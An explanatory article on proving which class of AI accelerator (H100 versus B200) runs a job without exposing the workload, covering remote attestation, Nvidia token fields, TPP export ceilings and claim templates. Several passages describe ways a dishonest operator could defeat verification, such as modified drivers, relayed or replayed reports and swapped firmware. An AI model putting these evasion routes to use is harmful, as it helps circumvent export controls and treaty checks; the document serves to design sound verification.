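# Verifying which class of AI chip is in use without revealing the workload

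## What is being proved, and to whom

Chip-class verification means checking which category of AI chip a computing job runs on. These chips are accelerators, which do many simple calculations in parallel and so run AI models far faster than general-purpose processors can. Most accelerators in AI data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), of which Nvidia's are the best known. Chip owners tend to keep their workloads private, so they are more likely to accept a check that doesn't reveal them.

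Suppose that an operator has permission to run one job on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Someone with a stake in that permission wants to know that the chips are H100s and not B200s, a later and much faster chip, but isn't allowed to see the AI model, the data or the cluster's schedule. The claim to be proved is that these 1,024 chips are H100s. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) uses the term "verifiable claims" for statements like this, which could be false and which evidence and argument can support or undermine. The term is looser than mathematical proof, and "proof" of a chip's class likewise usually means evidence that makes a lie difficult or unlikely.

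### Operator, verifier and relying party

The operator runs the chips and makes the claim about them. It knows all the relevant facts: what it bought, where the chips are, what they compute and when. Much of this information has commercial or military value, so even an honest operator has reason to keep it secret. A dishonest operator also needs to conceal a false claim, and the terms of the agreement determine which false claim benefits it. If it is permitted to use only H100s, it gains by passing off B200s as H100s. If it rents out machines at B200 prices, it gains by passing off H100s as B200s.

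The verifier examines the technical evidence. It may be a service of the chip maker, an auditing firm or a government laboratory. It uses the evidence it receives and the manufacturer's published data on genuine chips, and does not need the AI model. A corrupt verifier could certify chips that failed the check, and a curious one could keep the evidence and search it for information nobody agreed to disclose.

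The relying party is the regulator, customer or treaty partner that acts on the verifier's result. It knows the terms of the permission and, ideally, learns only whether the check passed or failed. It may want to keep its exact rules for judging results secret, since an operator could use them to work out what to evade. It may also want to learn more than it admits. For example, a rival state that asks about chip class could be hoping to find out how large the other side's clusters are.

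### How an H100 differs from a B200

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. It can be no larger than the reticle limit, the largest area a chip-making machine can print in one exposure. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* pointed out that the single die in Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was already approaching this limit. For the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia joined two dies of about that size with a 10-terabyte-per-second link so that they work as one GPU.

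*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) gives the areas and transistor counts in the table below. The other figures come from Nvidia's product page for the H100 and an Nvidia datasheet on the HGX B200, a board that carries eight B200s. The datasheet gives speed and memory bandwidth for the whole board, so the table shows one-eighth of each.

| | H100 (SXM version) | B200 |
|---|---|---|
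| Silicon | one die, 814 mm² | two joined dies, over 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | about 7.75 TB/s |
| Maximum design power | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Peak speed, 8-bit arithmetic | 3.96 petaFLOPS | 9 petaFLOPS |

A petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. Both peak speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, so they can be compared fairly, though few jobs reach either. SXM is the version of the H100 that plugs into a server board. Nvidia also sells an H100 NVL with 94 GB of memory, so a careful claim has to include the exact product name.

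The B200's rated peak speed is nearly 2.3 times the H100's. An operator that secretly used 1,024 B200s in place of the authorised H100s would have about 9.2 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS) instead of about 4.1. Or it could match the authorised cluster's peak speed with about 450 B200s and use the other 570 or so for unapproved work. The actual ratio varies by job, and can be larger in 4-bit arithmetic because the B200 has dedicated circuits for it and the H100 does not.

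A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power unless their class is also known, and several kinds of agreement depend on measuring computing power. A licence may allow one class of chip and forbid a stronger one. In export control, Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that effective checks on how buyers use exported chips could serve American security aims without sweeping bans on whole countries. Late in 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must verify the chips' location and authenticity, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). In billing, a customer who pays for B200s and receives H100s gets much less for the money. Nvidia cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which a B200 produced a million tokens (the word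 fragments a language model outputs) for about $0.02 and an H100 for about $0.09, although the two chips ran different software, which may account for part of the gap.

Treaty declarations raise the same problem on a larger scale. States would declare their large AI jobs, and each side would check that the other's declared jobs account for its computing capacity, which is known as compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a last step in which the data centre argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. That argument depends on the class of the chips as well as their number, because in one unverified hour a B200 can do more than two hours' worth of H100 work.

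### How a chip vouches for itself

The most direct evidence of a chip's class comes from the chip. In remote attestation, the chip issues a signed statement about itself, and a distant party checks it. This relies on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, even a slight change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A chip can therefore report which firmware (its built-in control software) it runs by giving the firmware's hash. The verifier compares this with the reference measurement, the hash that the manufacturer publishes for correct firmware.

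A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder signs a message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder signed exactly that message, but cannot use that key to sign. An accelerator built for attestation contains its own private key, the device identity key, which the manufacturer fixes in the chip and no other chip shares.

The verifier still has to know that a given public key belongs to a real H100 and not to a program on the operator's laptop. This is established by a certificate, a signed statement from some authority that a key belongs to a particular holder. Certificates form a chain in which the manufacturer's top key signs the certificate of a lower key, that key signs the next certificate, and so on down to the chip. The verifier has to trust only the top key in advance.

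Replay remains a risk. An operator could save a genuine report from an H100, replace the chip with a B200 and send the old report again. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the chip must include in what it signs.

To check one chip in the 1,024-chip job, the verifier sends it a nonce. The chip returns a signed attestation report that contains details of its identity, the hashes of its firmware and the nonce. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with the reference measurements. It then issues an attestation token, a signed list of results for the relying party.

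*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for exchanges of this kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester is the device that produces evidence. "Verifier" and "relying party" have the meanings given above. An endorser vouches that the device can collect and sign evidence honestly, and a reference value provider supplies the values for comparison. The manufacturer typically fills both of these last two roles.

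The chip is the attester in this scheme. The operator, which owns the chip, has no role of its own and is one of the parties the scheme must be secure against. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's owner must often be unable to extract its keys or modify the part that signs, and that attackers could forge evidence if they compromised the factory process that installs keys. Nvidia can hold several roles at once, because it endorses the chips, publishes the reference measurements and acts as verifier through the remote attestation service described in its documentation. That may be enough for a customer with a billing dispute, but it may not satisfy a treaty partner. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of verification that relies on features inside the chip.

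RFC 9334 also describes two routes that evidence can take, which differ in who sees it. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows only the result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The relying party doesn't need to read the evidence, but it may arrive in readable form, so an operator with secrets will prefer the passport model.

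A nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. The values in the report may be older, and the device's state may change a moment later. This is a serious limit when verifying firmware. It matters less for chip class, since an H100 cannot become a B200, but the exchange does not prevent the operator from moving the job to other chips once the verifier has its answer.

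Attestation is often discussed together with confidential-computing mode, in which the chip isolates and encrypts work so that the host machine cannot read it. Nvidia calls the H100 the first accelerator with this capability and also lists it on its Blackwell architecture page. The typical user rents a server and wants to keep the server's owner from reading the work. Before sending any data, that user requests attestation to check that the chip is genuine and the mode is on. In the 1,024-chip case, the operator may well own the servers, and the workload has to be kept from the verifier instead. Encrypting the workload does not hide the contents of the attestation report from whoever receives it.

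### Three separate secrets

An operator that asks for privacy may mean that nobody should learn what the workload is, which individual chips ran it, or how many chips the operator owns or uses. A method can protect any one of these and expose the others.

The workload here means the AI model, the data, the code and the schedule. The first three are also what Baker and colleagues chiefly mean by confidential information. An attestation report need not reveal any of the four, because an H100's identity and firmware can be the same whether the chip is training a chatbot or predicting the weather.

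Because each chip's device identity key is unique, an ordinary report shows which particular H100 answered, even though the relying party asked only whether an H100 did. Anyone who collects such reports can tell when two of them came from the same chip. This property, called linkability, lets a verifier follow a chip from job to job or, with sales records, trace it to its buyer. Birkholz and colleagues mention direct anonymous attestation, in which a device shows that it belongs to a large set of devices without showing which member it is. The set of chips that could have produced a given proof is called the proof's anonymity set.

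Chip identities can also reveal the size of the operator's fleet. The relying party already knows that the job uses 1,024 chips, but it does not know whether the operator owns 2,000 or 50,000, or how many hours a day they are busy. A verifier that counts the distinct chips it sees over a year of checks learns the minimum size of the fleet. But if identities are hidden completely, the verifier cannot tell one chip from another, and a single real H100 can answer 1,024 times while B200s run the job.

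### Signed statements and observed behaviour

Evidence of class can also come from telemetry, which is data on how the chips operate. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes a typical set: power use (including short spikes), utilisation, memory bandwidth, traffic between chips, heat and location. An attestation report is signed by the device with its own key, but telemetry usually reaches the verifier through software that the operator installs and manages. Its credibility therefore depends on the operator unless someone else controls the instruments.

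Telemetry can only sometimes distinguish one class of chip from another. A GPU that draws 900 watts hour after hour is not an H100 running within its 700-watt limit. But a reading of 650 watts could come from either an H100 or a B200, because a B200's power ceiling is configurable and a lightly loaded B200 draws less. Telemetry also reveals more about the work. The *hardware overview* from Vultr, a cloud company, lists a B200's power draw as about 140 watts at idle and up to 1,000 watts under load, so a log of power readings shows when the chips are working. In the 1,024-chip case, the log would reveal the schedule, which the relying party has no right to see.

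The two kinds of evidence can overlap. Under RFC 9334, a device's evidence may include telemetry. If a chip signed its own power readings, the operator could not alter them on the way to the verifier, but the readings would still disclose the schedule.

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supplies both kinds of evidence, but not for every chip. In May 2026 Nvidia listed Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation as supported, with attestation available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On those terms, an operator that enrolled its 1,024 H100s, which are Hopper chips, would send Nvidia a stream of data about their activity but would have to get signed evidence of their class another way.

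## Stating the hardware claim precisely

The claim "these chips are H100s" can be about the silicon inside the chips, the product Nvidia sells, or the chips' speed. Each reading covers a different set of chips, so evidence can show whether one is true without showing whether the others are.

A die family is every product built around one silicon design. Nvidia calls the H100's die GH100, and the B200 contains two dies called GB100. A product is a die plus a particular memory, power limit, mounting and name. A performance band includes every chip whose rated figures fall within stated limits, whoever made it. Under US export law, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall in the same band.

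### Products that share a die

Nvidia has sold the H100 as an SXM module, a PCIe card for ordinary servers, and the NVL card. All three use the GH100 die, according to *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. The H200 has the same die but more memory.

The table gives figures for a single GPU. The speeds leave out sparsity, so they are half of those Nvidia advertises. Most figures come from Nvidia's datasheets, including the *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026). The H200's memory and speed come from a reseller's page, SabrePC's *NVIDIA HGX Solutions*, and the limit on its bandwidth comes from an export rule of January 2026.

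| Product | Die | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe | GH100 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | 1,513 |
| H100 NVL | GH100 | 94 GB | 3.9 TB/s | 1,671 |
| H100 SXM | GH100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 |
| H200 | GH100 | 141 GB | under 6.5 TB/s | same as H100 SXM |
| B200 | two GB100 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 4,500 |
| B300 | two GB100 (unconfirmed) | about 260 GB | 7.75 TB/s | 4,500 |

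Nvidia also made the H800 and H20 from Hopper silicon for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links between chips, and the H20 has far lower processing speed. Proof that a chip contains a GH100 die is therefore of little use to a customer who pays for H200s, because the much slower H20 could pass the same check.

There is less evidence about Blackwell dies. On a personal page comparing Nvidia systems, Sun (2025) lists the B100, B200 and B300 as pairs of GB100 dies. But Nvidia rates a board of eight B300s at 10 teraFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and a board of eight B200s at 296, and this large gap suggests that the dies may differ. Anyone who wants to define a class as "GB100" should first ask Nvidia which products it covers.

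Product names are more exact than die names, but products with the same name can have different specifications. In an older datasheet, Nvidia used "H100 NVL" for a pair of cards with 188 GB of memory between them. In a later one, Nvidia used it for a single card with 94 GB and a rated speed per card about 16% lower. The B300's speed depends on the version. The researcher Glenn Lockwood lists about 15 petaFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic for the version in Nvidia's GB300 rack and 14 for the version on a standard HGX board. Sellers' figures can also differ from the manufacturer's. SabrePC lists 192 GB of memory for the B200, while Nvidia lists 180. A class definition should therefore include the exact version as well as the product name, and cite one dated document from the manufacturer.

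### Total processing performance

Defining a performance band requires a measure that applies to different chips. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, revised the technical notes on the calculation in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

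Sparsity does not count towards TPP. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 SXM with sparsity, and half of that is 1,979. The calculation is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

In 16-bit arithmetic the chip performs half as many operations per second as in 8-bit, but on numbers twice as long, so the formula gives the same result. Without bit length in the formula, a chip would look twice as powerful whenever its maker quoted its speed at half the precision.

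The H200 matches the H100 SXM's speed and so has the same TPP, about 15,800. Its larger memory makes no difference to this measure. For the B200, Nvidia lists 72 petaFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity across eight GPUs, which comes to 4,500 trillion operations per second for each GPU without it:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

The B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which also gives 36,000. The B300 matches the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic but performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. This gives 54,000, which is the figure used for the B300 because the highest result counts.

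The H100 figure can be checked against the cap of 790 million TPP that the US government announced for most countries in January 2025, under a rule it has since rescinded. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* quotes an analyst who equated the cap to nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each. If sparsity counted, the cap would have covered only about 25,000 H100s.

### The January 2026 ceilings

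The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials by default refused applications to export AI chips from the United States to China and Macau. They now judge an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets further conditions. Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with all of its working memory, inside and outside the chip's package. It excludes memory that the chip reaches over its external links if the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

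| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| H100 SXM | 15,832 | 3,350 | below both |
| H200 | about 15,800 | under 6,500 | below both |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | above both |

The Bureau names the H200 as an example of a chip below both limits. The B200 is well above both, even at the slightly lower bandwidth of 7,750 that Nvidia gives for the HGX version.

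Counting the wrong unit as one chip could change these results. One of the B200's two dies, counted alone, would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000, which is below both ceilings. The old two-card H100 NVL, counted as a single chip, would have a TPP of 31,664 and a bandwidth of 7,800, which is above both. A claim therefore has to state what counts as one chip, and the natural unit is the package that works as a single GPU.

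A chip below the ceilings still needs a licence to go to China. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that have high computing performance for their area. The lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. If a company in a third country applies to send the same H200 on to China, officials still presume denial. Because a chip's legal status depends partly on its route, inspecting the chip cannot establish that status.

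The ceilings appear to have remained in place through 2026. In November the Bureau issued a further rule on remote access to AI chips, and the summary in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions no change to them. A Bureau spokesperson said that month that H200 licensing still followed the January rule, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Bureau had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May, but by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

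The November rule instead uses total TPP across many chips. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked sites count together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. By the arithmetic above, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit, but only 334 B200s. A data centre that rents 500 chips to a Chinese company is therefore under the limit with H100s (7.9 million TPP) and over it with B200s (18 million).

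For the current range of products, proof of the die would be enough to check a chip against the January ceilings. Every GH100 product in the first table falls below both limits, and the Blackwell products fall above them. Even the B100, a cut-down Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 28,000, calculated from the speeds in Exxact's *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*. A relying party that cares only about these limits could accept the field in Nvidia's attestation token that names the die, without learning which product the operator bought. Proof of the die would no longer be enough if Nvidia paired the GH100 with much faster memory.

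### Presence and exclusion

A presence claim is that particular chips belong to a class, for example that these 1,024 chips are H100s. An exclusion claim is that no chip of a given class was used, for example that no B200 was used. The first can be true while the second is false, though operators and regulators can easily treat the two as equivalent.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the device identity key as fused onto the GPU, so a report that relies on the key is evidence about that GPU alone. If all 1,024 H100s answer the verifier correctly while B200s in the next room run the job, the presence claim is still true. Querying the H100s again would not reveal the B200s, because no one has queried the B200s.

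To prove exclusion, the verifier needs a complete list of the chips that could have done the work, so that it can check the class of each one. Showing that the list is complete is the hard part, because a chip's signature covers only its own identity and state. The verifier has to establish by other means that no chip is missing, as discussed later for whole clusters.

If the list is complete, the verifier doesn't have to test every chip. Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory must review each shipment before export, but it may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. The sample size needed depends on the smallest substitution that would matter. If 10 of the 1,024 chips were really B200s, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 36% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 3% of the time. If half of the chips were B200s, a sample of just ten would miss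 them all less than 0.1% of the time. However, sampling can't detect a chip that is missing from the list, whatever the sample size.

The kind of claim a relying party needs depends on whether it is enforcing a minimum or a maximum. A customer who has paid for 1,024 B200s wants at least that much hardware working on the job, so a claim of presence, linked to the job, is enough. A licence or treaty usually sets a maximum. The data centre in the earlier example has to show that its Chinese customer uses no more than 12 million TPP, and proof that 500 H100s serve that customer would not rule out other chips serving it too.

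### A template for a checkable claim

The operator and the relying party should agree on six points before anyone collects evidence. The table gives an example of each for the authorised job on 1,024 H100s, with a hypothetical period of 14 days.

| Point to settle | The 1,024-chip case |
|---|---|
| Class definition | Nvidia H100 SXM with 80 GB of memory, as specified in a named and dated Nvidia datasheet. One GPU package counts as one chip. |
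| Number of chips | Exactly 1,024 different chips. |
| Period | From the job's first computation to its last, within the 14 days that the licence allows. |
| Link to the job | These chips did all the accelerator work on the job registered under the licence. No other accelerator contributed. |
| Permitted disclosure | The relying party learns only whether each part of the claim passed. The verifier also sees the chips' identities, and may use them only for this check. Neither learns the model, data, code, schedule or size of the rest of the fleet. |
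| Assumed opponent | An operator that owns B200s, controls the servers, their software and the network, and can replay or redirect messages. It cannot extract a device identity key or corrupt Nvidia's factory. |

The word "different" in the second row means that one H100 cannot answer 1,024 times. The period matters because a chip's legal position can change after installation, and a check on the day of delivery would not cover that change. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, an operator may need new authorisation for chips it already has if it starts using them to serve restricted customers.

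The link to the job contains the exclusion claim, whose scope affects how much the operator must disclose. The claim can cover one job ("No other accelerator contributed to this job") or everything the operator owns ("The operator ran no B200 anywhere during these 14 days"). To prove the broader claim, the operator would have to account for its whole fleet without revealing the fleet's size, as the disclosure terms in the table require. If the licence restricts only the one job, the relying party does not need the broader claim.

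The strength of the evidence depends on the assumed opponent. A treaty partner might have to assume that a state can extract keys from a chip and that the manufacturer would help it. The last row of the table would then change, and a signed report would no longer be enough, even if the rest of the claim stayed the same.

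## Proving the class with the chip's own signed report

Nvidia's attestation procedure can show a verifier which die a chip contains, so it can distinguish an H100 from a B200. Products that share a die, such as the H100 and the H200, are harder to tell apart.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how Nvidia intends the steps to work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), examined the system from outside, on a server with H100s. They modified the open-source part of Nvidia's driver to record its exchanges with the chip, and captured attestation reports and certificates. The chip's firmware is closed, so they inferred much of its behaviour from these exchanges and from Nvidia's patents. An earlier version of their work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), describes its accounts of some components as "well-reasoned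 speculations".

### From the factory to the report

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a device identity key into each H100 using fuses, tiny circuit elements that nobody can reset. Nertney writes that the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. A verifier has to take this on trust, because it can't inspect the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company also fuses a private signing key into its Blackwell chips and never exposes it to software, firmware or the server.

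Each time the chip starts, each stage of secure boot checks that Nvidia signed the next piece of firmware before running it. Gu and colleagues take the order of the stages from an Nvidia engineer's post on a developer forum. Code in the chip's read-only memory checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU. On some boards, a separate security controller also checks this firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and starts another small processor called SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe how SEC2 starts, because it does so entirely inside the chip.

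Secure boot helps prevent a chip from reporting a false class. An operator might try to pass off a B200 as an H100 by loading firmware that reports the wrong model, but the chip should run only firmware signed by Nvidia.

The chip signs its reports with an attestation key, which it produces after each full reset by combining a secret from its fuses with measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

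The verifier requests a report by sending a nonce of at least 128 bits. The driver passes the nonce to the chip and returns the response. Nvidia uses a message format from SPDM, an industry standard that lets devices prove their identity and state. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Another block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.

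It isn't certain which processor inside the chip produces the report. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that SEC2 does, and that only SEC2 can read the device identity key. In 2023, speakers at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, said the Foundation Security Processor produces it. Both processors are inside the part of the chip that the verifier has to trust anyway, so Gu and colleagues conclude that it makes no difference to security which one produces the report.

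All of their experiments used H100s. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for Blackwell as identical, with the same software and the same results in the token. But the internals may differ. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver suggesting that SEC2 can start the GPU System Processor on Blackwell, the reverse of the H100's order.

### How the verifier checks the report

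The verifier begins with the certificates. Gu and colleagues found five in the H100's chain. The chip supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and Nvidia root certificates. The operator controls the driver and could substitute a false root, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It checks every signature up to that root and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

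If the chain is valid, the verifier uses the attestation key to check the report's signature, and then checks the nonce.

Next, the verifier needs the reference measurements. Nvidia generates a file of these values whenever it builds a version of the driver or of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier reads the chip's driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the matching files and checks Nvidia's signature on them. It then compares the hashes in the report with the values the files allow.

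If Nvidia's remote service runs these checks, it then issues an attestation token, which it signs with a key whose certificate lasts 24 hours. The token contains one overall result for the request and a separate set of results for each device. The relying party checks the signature and applies its own rules to the contents. A verifier can also run the checks on its own machines, though it still needs up-to-date reference files and revocation data from Nvidia.

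The relying party should choose the nonce itself. In the procedure Nertney describes, software on the customer's side generates it, which suits a customer checking a rented machine. In the 1,024-chip case, that software may run on the operator's computers, and an operator that chose the nonces could collect the reports in advance. The relying party therefore has to check that the token contains the nonce it chose. The token also has a field showing that the nonces match, but this confirms only that the report contains the nonce submitted with it, whoever chose that nonce.

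### Reading an attestation token

Intel's verification service can send evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's service and return the results in an Intel token. Intel (2026) publishes a sample covering Blackwell GPUs. The table shows the main results for one chip, with meanings based on the field definitions in Nvidia's *GPU Claims*.

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel` | GB100 | Hardware model of the GPU |
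| `oemid` | 5703 | Manufacturer of the firmware |
| `ueid` | a 48-digit number | Identity of this particular chip |
| `eat_nonce` | a 64-character string | Nonce used for the check |
| Report signature | verified | The attestation key signed the report |
| Certificate chain | valid, not revoked | The attestation key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU |
| `measres` | success | The measurements match the reference files |
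| `secboot` | true | Secure boot is on |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | Debugging access is off |

The `hwmodel` field identifies the chip's class, and in the sample it contains the name of a die. Intel lists the B200 as the Blackwell chip its service supports and describes the sample's chips as "Blackwell (GB100) GPUs". A B200 should therefore appear as GB100, as should any other product built from that die.

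Most of the other fields are about whether the chip is genuine. The signature and certificates show that a real Nvidia GPU produced the report, and the nonce shows that it did so recently. The manufacturer number, 5703, is the one Nvidia lists for itself in its reference files. The measurement, secure boot and debugging results are evidence that the chip is running approved firmware and that nobody is using debugging tools to interfere with it.

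The token also has an overall result, which is true in the sample and means that the GPUs passed Nvidia's checks. A genuine B200 passes just as a genuine H100 does, so a relying party that accepted any token with a true overall result would accept 1,024 B200s in place of 1,024 H100s. The relying party has to check the hardware model of every chip and confirm that the `ueid` numbers are all different. Those numbers and the version details disclose more than the chip's class, as a later section explains.

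Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in a request, so checking the 1,024-chip cluster through it would take at least 128 requests.

Nvidia defines another field, the architecture check, as true if the report comes from a Hopper chip or one from the previous generation, Ampere. In Intel's sample, the check is also true for GB100, a Blackwell die, so the definition appears to be out of date. A relying party that wrote its rules from the definition could wrongly take a true result as proof that a chip isn't a B200.

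Other verifiers use the same field names with different values. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists GCP_NVIDIA_H100 as the only possible value of `hwmodel` for a GPU, because the H100 is the only GPU that this Google service supports. Google's verifier applies this value as a label, although it looks more precise than the name of a die. The relying party's rules therefore have to specify both the token's issuer and the value to accept.

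### Telling an H100 from an H200 or H20

The `hwmodel` field probably can't distinguish these three products. Nvidia defines it only as "GPU Hardware Model" and lists no values, but its reference files suggest how it uses the term.

Nvidia's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes a driver file called NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. The name ends with the driver version, and GH100 is the die that the H100, H200 and H20 share. According to Nertney, the verifier finds the right file using the driver version and the "GPU model" in the evidence, so "GPU model" here seems to mean the die. The guide also prints a Blackwell reference file in which even the "GPU product name" is GB100. All three Hopper products would therefore most likely appear in a token as GH100.

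The names of the VBIOS files are more specific. One example in the guide is NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001. The final group is a VBIOS version, 96.00.5E.00.01, with the dots removed. The three groups before it look like codes for a particular board and variant of the chip, though the guide doesn't explain them. Nvidia has used a clearer name for a reference file for one of its network cards. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, that name includes the card's full part number, MCX713104AC-ADA.

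Gu and colleagues found that the verifier takes the VBIOS identifier from the signed report. If the H100, H200 and H20 have different identifiers, a verifier can use the report to tell them apart. The simplest way to find out would be for Nvidia to publish a table of identifiers and products. Without one, a verifier could buy or borrow a chip of each type, request a report from each and record the identifiers. Such a table would have gaps, because one product may come on several boards with different identifiers. An unfamiliar identifier would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that a claim was false.

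The verifier would also need to know how the chip obtains the codes. An operator trying to pass off an H20 as an H200 might install the H200's VBIOS, which has a valid Nvidia signature. This would fail if the codes come from fuses or if the H20 refuses firmware made for another product, but it might work if the codes come from the VBIOS itself. Only Nvidia can readily say how the chip obtains the codes, so a verifier should ask Nvidia before relying on them.

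None of the fields Nvidia defines for the current token contains the codes. A relying party that receives only the token sees the die and the VBIOS version. The version is another clue to the generation, because in published examples it begins with 96 on H100s and 97 on Blackwell chips. However, Nvidia doesn't present the number as a product label and could change the pattern in a later release. Someone has to examine the report itself to establish the exact product.

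A token that lists the chip as GH100 is enough under a licence that allows H100s and forbids B200s, but the customer in the earlier example, who paid for H200s and may have received H20s, needs more specific evidence.

### Why the driver's answer is weaker evidence

An administrator can find a chip's name more easily by running nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with Nvidia's driver and prints the product name of each GPU in the server. That name is often more precise than the one in the token, but it passes through software that the operator controls, and no key inside the chip signs it.

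Nvidia's attestation doesn't fill this gap. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified version of the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the server's operating system, and finding that the measurements still matched the reference files. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The "driver" measurements therefore cover firmware inside the GPU.

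An operator could change the driver to report every B200 as an H100, and nvidia-smi would print the false name. The modified driver could not turn a B200's signed report into an H100's, because any alteration would invalidate the signature. It could still forward the verifier's request to a real H100 in another room and return that chip's valid report.

Verification tools can mix values signed by the chip with values reported by software on the server. *cgpu-attest*, an open-source toolkit by doflink, sorts GPUs into families by patterns in their names. Its sample output prints "NVIDIA H200 NVL" next to the attestation result, so a reader could easily assume that the chip had signed the name. Even a field inside a signed token may depend on the driver. Google Cloud warns that the field for confidential-computing mode in its tokens "attests to the GPU driver only". A relying party should check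 whether each value it uses came from the chip's signed report or from software on the server.

### Genuine chips that fail the check

A genuine H100 can fail attestation because of an ordinary repair. Nvidia says in an advisory that it can permanently switch off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses, so that customers can keep using the chips. The repair changes the measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values as legitimate, so the mismatch looks like tampering. Nvidia lists five affected driver versions and advises customers to upgrade.

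A small proportion of such chips would be enough to cause trouble on a large cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of H100s had repaired memory. A cluster of 1,024 would contain about ten on average, and the chance of having none would be less than 0.01%. If the agreement required every chip to pass, an honest operator using an affected driver would almost always fail.

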